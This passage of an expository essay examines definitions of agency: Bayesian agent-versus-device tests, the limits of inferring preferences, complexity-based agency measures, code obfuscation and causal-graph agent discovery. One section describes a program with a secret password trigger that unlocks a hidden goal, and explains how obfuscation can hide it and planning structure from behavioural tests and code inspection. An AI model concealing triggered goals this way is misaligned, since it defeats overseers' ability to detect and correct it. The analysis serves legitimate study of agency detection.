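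When the triangle changes goals, it heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. This is a very inefficient route to any single balloon, so if the goal is assumed to be fixed, the device description scores much better than the agent description. A second version of the calculation lets the goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, because people often switch goals in the middle of what they are doing. The agent description's score then improves from 92.14 to 30.30 for the same moves, which makes it better than the device description's. If the goal actually stays the same, allowing for changes worsens the score by at most the logarithm of t + 1. The calculation also shows which balloon is the likely target at each step, though the target remains unclear while the triangle is in a corridor that leads to several balloons.

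Neither side predicts the random moves well. Giving each direction a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which beats both. The observer still ends up 92 percent confident that the triangle is a device, because the method assumes that every record comes from one side or the other. This agrees with the ordinary view that dice are not agents, but only because no balloon explains the moves.

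### A short goal and a long list of weights

Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it takes that path. Orseau and colleagues put AlphaGo's policy network at the other extreme because its goal is much shorter to describe than its weights, even though the network is as reactive as a thermostat.

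The researchers did not run their calculation on the network, but invented numbers can show how it might turn out. Suppose a network has a million 16-bit weights, always plays the move it rates highest, has 200 legal moves to choose from at every turn, and picks the best move half the time.

- An observer who knows nothing about Go needs log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, to record each move.
- An observer who knows the goal and can work out the best move needs 4.8 bits on average.
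- An observer who has the weights predicts every move exactly, but must first spend 16 million bits on stating them.

The goal is the better description for about the first 3.3 million moves, and the weights are better after that. The same switch eventually happens for any fixed policy that falls short of its goal, as long as the set of devices includes that policy and the available goals stay simple. A long enough record will therefore lead us to classify an imperfect agent as a device. This is odd if agency is a lasting property of the system, but reasonable if we only want to know which description to use with the data we have.

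The observer in this example can also find the best move in any position, because the shortest route to a balloon is easy to work out on a small map of cells. Nobody can do this for Go, where almost all of the difficulty lies in getting from the goal to the moves, yet the method penalises only the length of the goal's description. Orseau and colleagues noticed that this can bias the comparison towards agents. If the observer penalises devices for their running time (using what they call a speed prior) but does not penalise agents for planning time, then "everything may look like an agent". They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, which partly corrects the bias but has no deeper justification.

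### The goal of doing exactly this

The gridworld has four goals because the researchers listed four. If an observer may consider any goal at all, every policy is optimal for one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the goal as a reward function:

R(s, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

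By this standard, a clock that runs slow perfectly achieves its goal of running slow in just that way.

McGregor and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the observer attributes both a goal and beliefs about the environment. For every deterministic policy, they construct an imaginary environment in which only that policy is optimal, because any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. This doesn't work for policies that choose at random, because if a random mixture is optimal, so is each deterministic policy in it, and the mixture can't be the only optimal policy. They call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to detect agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. Simon McGregor had also worked on *Agents and Devices*, and the later paper names its Bayesian approach as one that would have to overcome the problem.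 McGregor and colleagues leave the problem unsolved, since their framework determines which goals and beliefs an observer may attribute without contradiction, but not which are more natural or useful. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

Adding a single goal of this kind would reverse the gridworld result for circling. Suppose a fifth goal rewards every move that continues the circle. All 25 moves are then best moves, and their probability given this goal is 1 in 26. If each goal has a weight of one fifth, G is at least 1 in 130. The probability on the device side was about 1 in 66 million, so the odds would be roughly 500,000 to 1 that the circling triangle is an agent.

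This is cheating, because we wrote the fifth goal after seeing the path and gave it the same weight as "reach the red balloon". The observer can prevent this by penalising complicated goals. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues give a device whose description takes ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and they propose doing the same for reward functions. "Do exactly this" then has no advantage, because the goal has to contain the whole policy and is about as long as the policy itself. A goal like "win at chess" still gets only a small penalty because its description is short.

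How well the penalty works depends on how much there is to compress. For the circling triangle, the fifth goal wins if we can state it in 21 bits and loses at 22. Computers usually store a letter in eight bits, so 21 bits is less than three letters. A language might manage that if it had a built-in symbol for "circle", but would otherwise need far more. The choice of programming language changes description lengths by up to a constant, which matters little for long descriptions but decides this case. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation is the string "0" and all its rivals are extremely long. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

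In chess, the goal is so much shorter than a table of replies that it would remain shorter in any ordinary language. But the table is not the shortest description of the policy, and the device may itself be a short program that contains the goal and a planner. The penalty stops us from calling everything an agent, but it doesn't guarantee that a goal will do better than the best policy description.

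Armstrong and Mindermann found a further difficulty. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent plans perfectly apart from random slips, whereas people make systematic mistakes. An observer of people has to infer both their goals and how they get from goals to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this second part the planner, and they show that for every policy there are three strange combinations of planner and goal that are close to the shortest possible:

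- a planner that ignores all rewards and follows the policy anyway, combined with a goal that never rewards anything
- a planner that takes whatever action pays most right now, combined with the goal "do exactly this"
- a planner that takes whatever action pays least, combined with a goal that penalises doing exactly this.

Their argument starts with any planner and goal that together produce the policy. One more instruction gives the policy itself, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three combinations. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest combination that produces the policy, at least in a language that expresses such instructions briefly. A similar trick turns any sensible account into its opposite. We can say that a chess program tries to win and picks good moves, or that it tries to lose and picks the worst moves for losing, and the second account is only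 slightly longer.

They conclude that we cannot infer what a person wants from simplicity alone. They also argue that any sensible account of a person is much longer than the strange ones, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This second claim is a conjecture, supported mainly by the variety of human judgments about what is rational. The planner that ignores all rewards is the most troublesome for telling agents from mechanisms, because it is just a description of the policy. If observers may choose any planner, they can describe a clock as an agent that wants nothing and moves its hands anyway.

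### Counting only the complexity that a goal requires

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann and argues that behaviour alone can reveal a goal. She proposes measuring how hard it is to do as well as a given system does, and then subtracting the cost of stating the goal. For a policy π, her measure is

g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

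U is a goal, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every complete history. M is a general-purpose computer that fixes the system's expectations by making worlds with shorter programs on M more likely. K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve U at least as well as π on average. Suppose the simplest policy that plays chess as well as a certain program takes 50,000 bits to describe, and the goal and expectations together take 2,000. The program then scores at least 48,000.

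The policy π is itself one of the policies that do as well as π, so the score can never be much higher than the length of the policy's shortest description. Thermostats and clocks score low because their policies have short descriptions. The goal "do exactly this" yields a score of about zero, since the observer has to subtract the length of the goal's description, which is about as long as the policy's. A table filled in by coin tosses has a very long description, but for any simple goal it achieves, a simple policy could probably do just as well. Kosoy conjectures that most random policies score low.

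Her measure keeps part of the idea that agents combine simple goals with complicated internals, but it counts only the complexity that any policy would need in order to achieve the goal equally well. A scrambled thermostat's thousands of lines of code don't raise its score, because a one-line policy heats the room just as well.

Kosoy also considers measuring difficulty as the logarithm of one over the probability that a random policy would do as well. If one random policy in a million does as well, the difficulty is about 20 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal. The result depends on how the random policies are drawn. Commenters on *Predca Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol* noticed that if every sequence of actions is equally likely, the method may conclude that a person's goal is to act exactly as a copy of that person's brain would act. For the hourly thermostat,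 matching all 33,554,430 rows by chance would count for one bit per row, while the goal "follow the thermostat's rule" might take a hundred bits, so the thermostat would score more than 33 million bits. Kosoy's version avoids this by making policies with short programs more likely. A random draw then produces the thermostat's rule with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the score falls to around zero.

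Changing the programming language shifts g by at most a constant, so a score of five bits means little, but a large enough score stays large in any reasonable language. Kosoy accepts that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", but hopes that a highly agentic policy will largely determine which utility function we can ascribe to it. She conjectured this for ideal agents that no finite program can match, allowing for changes of scale. A commenter proposed changing the value of outcomes far from anything the policy does, such as a bizarre Go position that never comes up in its games. Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture as stated, because the best policy stays the same even if every history that follows an action the agent never takes is made worthless, and she suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

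Another commenter objected that some very capable optimisers would score low. A short program can search for the best action by brute force, and a few more symbols can make the search extremely deep, for example by setting its depth with a very fast-growing function. Such a program might achieve its goal very well, but its policy takes barely longer to describe than the goal, so subtracting one length from the other leaves almost nothing. Similarly, the chess program that fits on a page can't score much more than the length of that page, however far ahead it searches.

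Kosoy replied that she knew of this problem and regarded the version with unlimited computing power as a toy model. A realistic measure would have to count computation as well as length. For instance, if we add the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, a search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the total as n stored bits. A program that searches deeply would then no longer count as simple, even if its code is short.

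## Obfuscated programs and the limits of reading code

Suppose a thermostat runs a one-line program that turns on the heating when the temperature is below 20. A programmer rewrites it to multiply the temperature by 7, add 3 and turn on the heating when the result is below 143, which gives the same answer at every temperature. She then adds variables that never affect the result and branches that never run, and rewrites those in the same way, until the program is 5,000 lines long.

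People write obfuscated programs for fun. Frans van Dorsselaer won the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest with a program that translates between ordinary text and Morse code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reprints his code. Few programmers could follow it, although one sentence is enough to describe what it does.

If an agent is a system whose policy has a short description and whose parts have a long one, only the 5,000-line thermostat is an agent. Anyone who wants to keep the claim has to explain what "complicated internals" means.

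### The code as written and the shortest code

We can measure a program's complexity by the length of its code as written, or by the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, give an example from algebra. Multiplying out (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶ produces a sum of eight terms with coefficients as large as 22,880. The original expression and the sum are instructions of different lengths for computing the same polynomial, so the shortest equivalent instructions have the same length for both.

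The two thermostats are equally simple if we measure a system's complexity by the shortest program that produces its policy, so the counterexample disappears. But every system with the same policy has the same shortest program, so this measure does not depend on how the system was built. The claim was supposed to compare a system's policy with its internals, and under this measure it concerns only the policy. For example, a chess program that searches and a table of the same replies are equally complex, although only the program plans.

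### A planner is also a short program

Agents have short programs too, which is a second problem for this measure. Suppose a planner is a program of c bits that takes any goal and works out the best action after any history, with a model of the surroundings built in. If we add a goal u that takes ℓ(u) bits to state, we have a complete program for the agent's policy. Therefore

K(policy) ≤ ℓ(u) + c.

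The same planner works for every goal, so c is a constant. The argument has the same form as the invariance theorem, the result about switching programming languages, except that the planner translates goals into actions. Orseau and colleagues call such a planner an "interpreter" for all agents.

They point out the consequence for their own method when the observer ignores running time and considers every computable device. For each goal u, with weight 2^−ℓ(u), there is a device consisting of the planner and that goal. It makes the same predictions and has a weight of at least 2^−(ℓ(u) + c). Adding up over all goals gives

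D ≥ 2^−c × G,

so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. If c is 1,000 bits, those odds could still be enormous. But the limit is the same for a perfect chess player as for a program that finds its way out of a small maze. It also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, c might be ten bits, and no record of any length could then push the odds above about 1,000 to 1.

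The reverse also holds, at least for devices that don't act at random, because describing the goal "do exactly what this device does" takes only a fixed number of bits more than describing the device. If the observer doesn't know the error rate, that adds about ten bits over a record of a thousand steps. So if we ignore computing time, the best goal description and the best device description of a system differ in length by little more than a constant, and a real agent has a short mechanism just as a thermostat does.

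### Charging for running time

The planner's code may be short, but running it can take a very long time. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest the speed prior, a way of weighting programs that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. Filan, Leike and Hutter returned to it in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In a simple version of the prior, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^−ℓ / t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of code does.

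If the chess program that looks six moves ahead takes one step for each of its 729 million positions, those steps add about 29 bits to the complexity of describing the program as a device. This penalty grows with the depth of the search, so the advantage of the goal description no longer has a fixed limit. But the penalty grows slowly. Searching to the end of an eighty-move game would mean examining about 10¹¹⁸ positions, which no computer could ever do, yet the penalty is only 393 bits, the equivalent of 49 characters of code. An observer who has to run the program needs a harsher penalty.

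Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in 1988. The depth of an object, such as a string of digits, is the shortest time in which a program can produce it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that the allowance of s bits keeps the depth stable when the object or the programming language changes slightly. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole list, and that program can print it quickly.

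The same essay describes a "slow growth law" for depth. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance has only a low probability of doing so. A program that scrambles code is a fast process and the one-line thermostat is shallow, so the 5,000 lines are almost certainly shallow too, however random they look. A full table of perfect chess replies is probably deep, because nobody knows a short program that could fill it in quickly. If so, its history almost certainly includes a long computation or another deep object. This makes more precise the argument that Block's table of conversations must have had an intelligent source.

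Depth cannot define agency, though. If we run the Game of Life for a trillion ticks from a simple starting pattern, the final grid may well be deep even if nothing on it pursues a goal.

The following figures compare four systems. The lookup table has one bit for each possible history of the hourly thermostat in a day. Its size in bits and the number of chess positions are calculated, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

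| System | Goal, in bits | Code as written, in bits | Shortest program with the same behaviour, in bits | Fewest steps per decision for a program of about that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain thermostat | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Obfuscated thermostat | 100 | 1,600,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Lookup table for the thermostat | 100 | 33,554,430 | 100 | 10 |
| Chess planner, six moves ahead | 2,000 | 20,000 | at most 3,500 | 729,000,000, unless there is a shortcut |

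The obfuscated thermostat's code is 16,000 times as long as its goal, while the chess planner's is only ten times as long, so comparing the goal with the code as written would make the thermostat much more of an agent than the chess planner. Using the shortest program for each system removes this absurd result but leaves little difference between the four systems, since even the chess planner needs less than twice as many bits as its goal. Only the number of steps clearly separates the chess planner from the others. We have to use the fewest steps that a short program needs, because a programmer could also make the thermostat take more steps by having it count to a billion before every decision.

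Penalising running time can also cause the opposite error, which Orseau and colleagues noted, in which everything looks like an agent. Suppose a slow, aimless device takes 100 bits to describe and runs for 2⁵⁰ steps. As a device it scores 150 bits, 50 of them for running time. As an agent with the goal "do exactly what this device does", it might score 130 bits, because the score counts the length of the goal but not the time spent working out what the goal requires. The 20-bit difference makes the odds about a million to one that the device is an agent.

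Their remedy, counting the goal's length twice, raises the figure to 260 bits, which makes the device description better again. But the remedy can also count against real planners. If a planner takes 1,000 bits and its running time adds 29, every goal longer than 1,029 bits scores worse on its own than when packaged with the planner as a device. This includes the 2,000-bit chess goal in the table.

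Penalizing both descriptions for running time doesn't help, because planning then adds the same penalty to each and the advantage of the goal description shrinks back to the constant c. The repair works only if the observer can plan with less computation than the device description assumes. That assumption is reasonable for an experienced chess player, who can often spot a good move without searching millions of positions. Orseau and colleagues also mention a possible prior that depends on the observer's computing limits and background knowledge, which would make the assumption explicit.

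### Deciding behaviour from code

All these measures require the observer to find out what a program does. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can do this from the code. The theorem covers any property that depends only on the function a program computes, including the inputs on which it fails to halt. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

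We can derive this for thermostats from the halting problem. Given any program P, we can build a new program that, whatever the temperature, first runs P, ignores its result and then applies the one-line rule. If P eventually halts, the new program behaves like the thermostat, though perhaps more slowly. If P runs forever, the heating never comes on. A procedure that could recognise every program equivalent to the thermostat would therefore let us determine whether P halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

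The theorem assumes no limit on running time or input length, and it rules out only a method that works for every program. A patient programmer may still be able to prove that the 5,000 lines are equivalent to the one line. The theorem also doesn't apply to the hourly thermostat if the thermostat runs for only one day and has a deadline for each decision, because we could then test all 33,554,430 histories. With one reading a minute, the question would still be decidable in principle, but there would be more than 10⁴³³ histories, too many for anyone to test.

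Barak and colleagues consider what happens to Rice's theorem when we replace "decidable" with "decidable in a reasonable time". They work with circuits, each a network of simple logic gates that takes a fixed number of input bits, and call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the circuit. The obvious translation of the theorem fails, because whether a circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0 depends only on its behaviour, and we can find out by running it once.

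They therefore conjecture that if we can efficiently decide a property of a circuit's behaviour from its description, we can also do so efficiently just by running it on inputs of our choice. If so, reading the code never makes an infeasible question of this kind feasible. They leave the conjecture open but disprove a broader version, in which the procedure for deciding the property has to be right only about circuits of some restricted kind. The disproof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it uses circuits whose code reveals something that running them does not.

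### What scrambled code can give away

The strictest standard for obfuscation treats the scrambled program as a "virtual black box", which a reader can use but not look into. An obfuscator that meets this standard must satisfy three conditions:

- The scrambled program computes the same function as the original.
- It is at most polynomially longer than the original, and at most polynomially slower.
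- For every efficient reader who sees the scrambled code and answers yes or no, there is an efficient procedure that can only run the program and that answers yes with almost the same probability.

In work first presented in 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no efficient obfuscator meets this standard for all programs, or even for all circuits. If one-way functions exist, the result for circuits holds even when the obfuscator has unlimited time.

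Their basic argument uses two programs that share two secret random strings, α and β. The program C returns β when its input is α and returns zeros for anything else. The program D takes another program as input, runs it on α and returns 1 if the output is β. Someone who can only run these programs on chosen inputs learns practically nothing. If α is 128 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, so in practice they cannot distinguish C from a program that always returns zeros.

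Someone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can feed it into D, which then returns 1. If we replace C with the program that always returns zeros, D almost certainly returns 0. This person has learned something that running the programs separately would not have revealed, without having to understand any of the code.

Combining C and D, with an extra input bit to choose between them, gives a program that no method can turn into a black box. Circuits need a more elaborate construction because the scrambled circuit may be too large to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues therefore use encryption to build a special family of circuits. An efficient procedure can recover the original code of a circuit in this family from any circuit that computes the same function, but an efficient observer who can only run the circuit has only a negligible chance of recovering the code.

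These programs are contrived, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem doesn't imply that we can unscramble every program. It also has little to do with thermostats, because an observer who knows that a device heats below some whole number of degrees between 0 and 63 can find the number by testing six well-chosen temperatures. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested in 1976 making programs incomprehensible by adding unneeded variables and statements, they noted that the function itself must be complicated enough that nobody can identify it from its inputs and outputs.

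Barak and colleagues show that any function we can learn completely by running it is trivial to obfuscate in the black-box sense, because we can learn the function and write a new program for it. By this standard, the plain one-line program is a perfect obfuscation of the 5,000-line one, because its code reveals nothing we couldn't learn by testing it on a few temperature readings. The standard concerns whether the code reveals more than the behaviour does, so a program can meet it and still be easy to read.

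### Hiding how a program was written

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two circuits that are the same size and give the same output on every input. After one of the two is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can identify which one it was with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The standard doesn't cover circuits that behave differently, so an obfuscated circuit may still reveal everything about its function.

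Such an obfuscator is easy to describe if it has no time limit. It goes through all circuits of the original's size in alphabetical order and returns the first that computes the same function. It therefore returns the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of the same size. This search would take far too long for most circuits, and for decades nobody knew how to build an efficient obfuscator whose security rested on assumptions that cryptographers trusted.

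Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard enough:

- solving systems of linear equations in which every equation contains a small random error
- solving systems of linear equations in which only a small share of the equations contain errors, but those errors can be large
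- telling truly random bits from the output of a generator that turns n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits, for some τ above zero, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits
- a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem, familiar from public-key cryptography, in a pair of groups linked by a special map.

"Hard enough" means that efficient attacks on these problems have at most a subexponentially small chance of doing better than guessing, a stronger requirement than usual. In their 2022 survey, Jain and colleagues no longer need the assumption about small errors in every equation, and they replace the Diffie–Hellman assumption with a related one. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though cryptographers have studied the problems for years and use them for many other purposes.

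If we pad the one-line thermostat program with idle gates until its circuit is as large as that of the 5,000-line program, and run both through the obfuscator, no efficient procedure can reliably tell them apart by reading the resulting code. A test for agency based on the code would therefore have to give both the same result.

In practice, scrambled code gives much weaker protection. Jain and colleagues report that attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation methods before it ended. The methods with security proofs are still too slow to use. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised June 2026) says that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical", even though it estimates that its method makes one stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

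A quantum computer could also break the construction of Jain and colleagues in polynomial time. Researchers are looking for replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions (for example, Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025, *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*). Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) warn that all current candidates of this type rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. A programmer today can therefore make a thermostat's code hard to read, but has no practical way to guarantee that it stays unreadable.

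### A planner disguised as a jumble

The reverse case is a real planner whose code looks like a structureless mechanism. Noughts and crosses is a manageable example because it has fewer than a million possible sequences of moves. One program searches ahead for the best move, while another looks up the same replies in a table. We write both as circuits, pad the smaller one to the same size and obfuscate both.

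A test for planning structure might look for a model of the board, a part that compares possible futures and a record of which outcomes count as wins. If the assumptions behind the obfuscation are true, any efficient test, including one nobody has thought of yet, must give a positive result about equally often on the two obfuscated circuits, because otherwise it would reveal which circuit came from the planner. The test therefore either misses the planner or wrongly detects one in the table.

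Whether the obfuscated planner still plans depends on the obfuscator. The slow method that returns the first equivalent circuit in alphabetical order gives the same circuit for the planner and the table, so that circuit has the structure of either design only by coincidence. A method based on encryption presumably still carries out the search, but on data that an outsider cannot read. In that case the planning structure is present, and a reader with unlimited time might find it, but no efficient reader could. Deciding whether encrypted steps count as the same structure would require a more exact definition of structure than most structural accounts of agency provide.

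In either case the program behaves as before. It still never loses at noughts and crosses, and anyone can check a few games. Obfuscation does not change such facts about behaviour, though Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding them for programs without limits on input or time. But obfuscation may erase a structural fact or hide it from any efficient test.

A designer might try to preserve the evidence by marking the code, for instance with a hidden label recording that it came from a planner. Barak and colleagues show that this conflicts with indistinguishability obfuscation. If a mark leaves the program's function exactly unchanged, an efficient obfuscator of this kind can be used to remove it. If the mark survived obfuscation, checking for it would distinguish an obfuscated marked circuit from an obfuscated unmarked one with the same function and size. Their proof doesn't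 cover marks that change the program's output on a few inputs.

Obfuscation can also hide part of a policy that ordinary use never reveals. For example, a thermostat might follow the usual rule until it receives a secret 128-bit password, then pursue some elaborate goal. Testing it on ordinary temperatures won't expose that goal, and guessing the password is hopeless. Reading the code may not help either. Barak and colleagues cite earlier constructions as a form of obfuscation for functions that return 1 on exactly one input, as a password check does. They also prove that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, given suitably padded circuits, makes any two circuits about as hard to tell apart as any other obfuscator could. So if some method can make the thermostat with the password look like an ordinary one, indistinguishability obfuscation can too.

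Unlike the thermostat with 5,000 useless lines, which has a simple policy despite its tangled code, this one has a policy that really is more complicated than "heat when the room is below 20". Every practical observer would think otherwise, because its recorded behaviour is simple. A simple record of behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a simple policy.

### Hard to read or complicated

A system is legible to an observer who has the time and skill to find its parts description and use it. The 5,000-line thermostat is simple but illegible to most people. A printed table of a thousand coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, but a child can read any entry. Publishing the thermostat's original code would make the thermostat legible without changing anything inside it.

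Some authors think agency should depend on how easily a system can be understood. For Orseau and colleagues, a system's classification depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. On this view, calling a system an agent is more like calling it unfamiliar than calling it heavy. People need to predict machines they cannot take apart, and a concept that suits their actual abilities is more useful than one that suits an ideal reader. Two people who classify the same device differently may each be right about which description works better for them.

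If whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what the observer knows about it, an engineer and a customer can disagree without either being mistaken, and the thermostat may stop being an agent for the customer after reading the manual. Someone who wants to know what the device will do, or whether it could become dangerous, has little use for a property that changes while the device stays the same. We could instead say that the code is hard to read, without using the word "agent".

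Even on the observer-relative view, the obfuscated thermostat need not count as an agent. When code is too hard to read, an observer has reason to study the program's behaviour instead. For the thermostat, a few readings are enough to find the rule "heat when the room is below 20", and a goal adds nothing to that rule. An observer watching an unreadable chess program finds no short rule for its moves, so the goal of winning is the best available guide to them. Unreadable code therefore gives an observer reason to describe a program by its goal only when its policy is also hard to state or compute.

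Those who think agency shouldn't depend on the observer can define it by the length of the shortest program and the least time that program needs, even if nobody knows either value. This agrees with Dennett's view that a pattern can exist even if nobody finds it. But no observer can apply such a measure with certainty, because the length of the shortest program is uncomputable and someone may always find a shortcut.

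The game of Nim has such a shortcut. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and a short formula based on the pile sizes written in binary gives a winning move whenever there is one. A program that searches every continuation can choose the same moves as a program that uses the formula. Because the formula is short and fast, the observer-independent measure classes both programs as simple mechanisms, even the one that examines thousands of continuations before each move. If someone discovered a comparable formula for chess, it would show that the measure had always been low for perfect chess players.

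Many people will think that the searching matters and that the measure misses it. We cannot tell which program is searching from a record of ordinary Nim games, and if the code is obfuscated, we might not be able to tell by reading it either. We could still change the rules and see which program changes its play.

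## Testing whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects

Suppose the rules of Nim change so that whoever takes the last object loses instead of winning. If one pile has one object and the other has two, the old formula takes one object from the larger pile, which used to win but now loses. The right move is to take both objects from that pile. A program that searches every continuation will find this move, provided someone has updated its rules, while a program that uses the formula will still take one object.

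Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on experiments of this kind. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, so it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

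### A mouse on an icy floor

Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs to define "would change" precisely. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. An intervention is a change that an experimenter imposes from outside.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse gets where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The graph is

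choice → position → cheese,

where the last variable is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

Three dominoes in a row have a graph of the same shape, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables. The choice, the position and the cheese are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a shorter account by the same researchers, labels the three mechanisms as the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese.

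The two layers are easiest to tell apart if the mouse plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. Pushing the mouse left once, after it has finished learning, intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse cannot prepare for it. Putting the cheese on the left in most rounds intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about this and adopt a new policy.

If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The first row below uses the paper's figures, and the others reverse one or both of them.

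| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Reversing either the ice or the cheese makes left the better choice, and reversing both makes right better again. If the mouse learns to adapt to these changes, the graph needs arrows from the iciness and the distribution of the cheese to the mouse's policy. These arrows run in the opposite direction to those between the object-level variables, because the policy depends on facts about what happens after the choice.

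If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if the adaptation persists when the variable being adapted to has no further effects, but stops when the choice has no effects. The arrow from the distribution of the cheese to the policy is terminal, but the arrow from the iciness to the policy is not.

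Their procedure for finding agents then has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. Cut the relevant links to find out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility (something an agent values for its own sake) if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

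With the dominoes, no mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure finds no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct graph under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that every agent choose optimally after every intervention and that the experimenter be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Real mice don't always choose optimally, and real laboratories can't control variables this freely. Another assumption is that terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions, which comes close to assuming that only agents adapt for the sake of consequences. The theorem therefore shows that the experiments can locate ideal agents among ordinary mechanisms, but it is not independent evidence that adaptation makes something an agent. The procedure can also fail to separate ideal agents that share a utility,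 so a person and a robot helper with the same goal come out as a single agent.

### Reversing the heater

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. The thermostat's policy hasn't changed, so by their definition it is not an agent.

The 5,000-line thermostat fails in the same way, because at 18 degrees it also switches on the unit that is now cooling the room. Two programs that give the same output for every history of inputs will respond identically to any experiment that reaches them through their inputs, however complicated one of them is. Adding every line of code to the causal graph wouldn't change the result, because none of the lines changes when the heater does.

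A thermostat can pass the test with a few extra lines of code. It could switch the unit on, check the temperature ten minutes later, and reverse its rule if the room is colder. Its code and policy would still be short, so passing the test requires neither a long program nor a complicated policy. Scrambling its code wouldn't make it fail.

Obfuscation can still interfere with the test if the experimenter cannot convey the change through the program's inputs. Suppose the searching Nim program has the winning condition written into its code. If we change the rule of the game without changing that line, the program will keep searching for wins under the old rule. We can edit the line if the code is tidy, but we may never find it if the code is well obfuscated. Kenton and colleagues require interventions that the agent's policy can respond to, so a failure here would not count against the program.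 But the experimenter may not know whether the program was unable to adapt or had no information about the change. Even if we can edit the line, it is unclear whether doing so gives the same program new information or replaces it with a different program.

### Designers, evolution and training

The thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known the unit would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. The same applies to the scrambled version, because its programmer would have reversed the rule before scrambling it.

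They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, similarly. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The resulting policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes when its actions start to have different effects.

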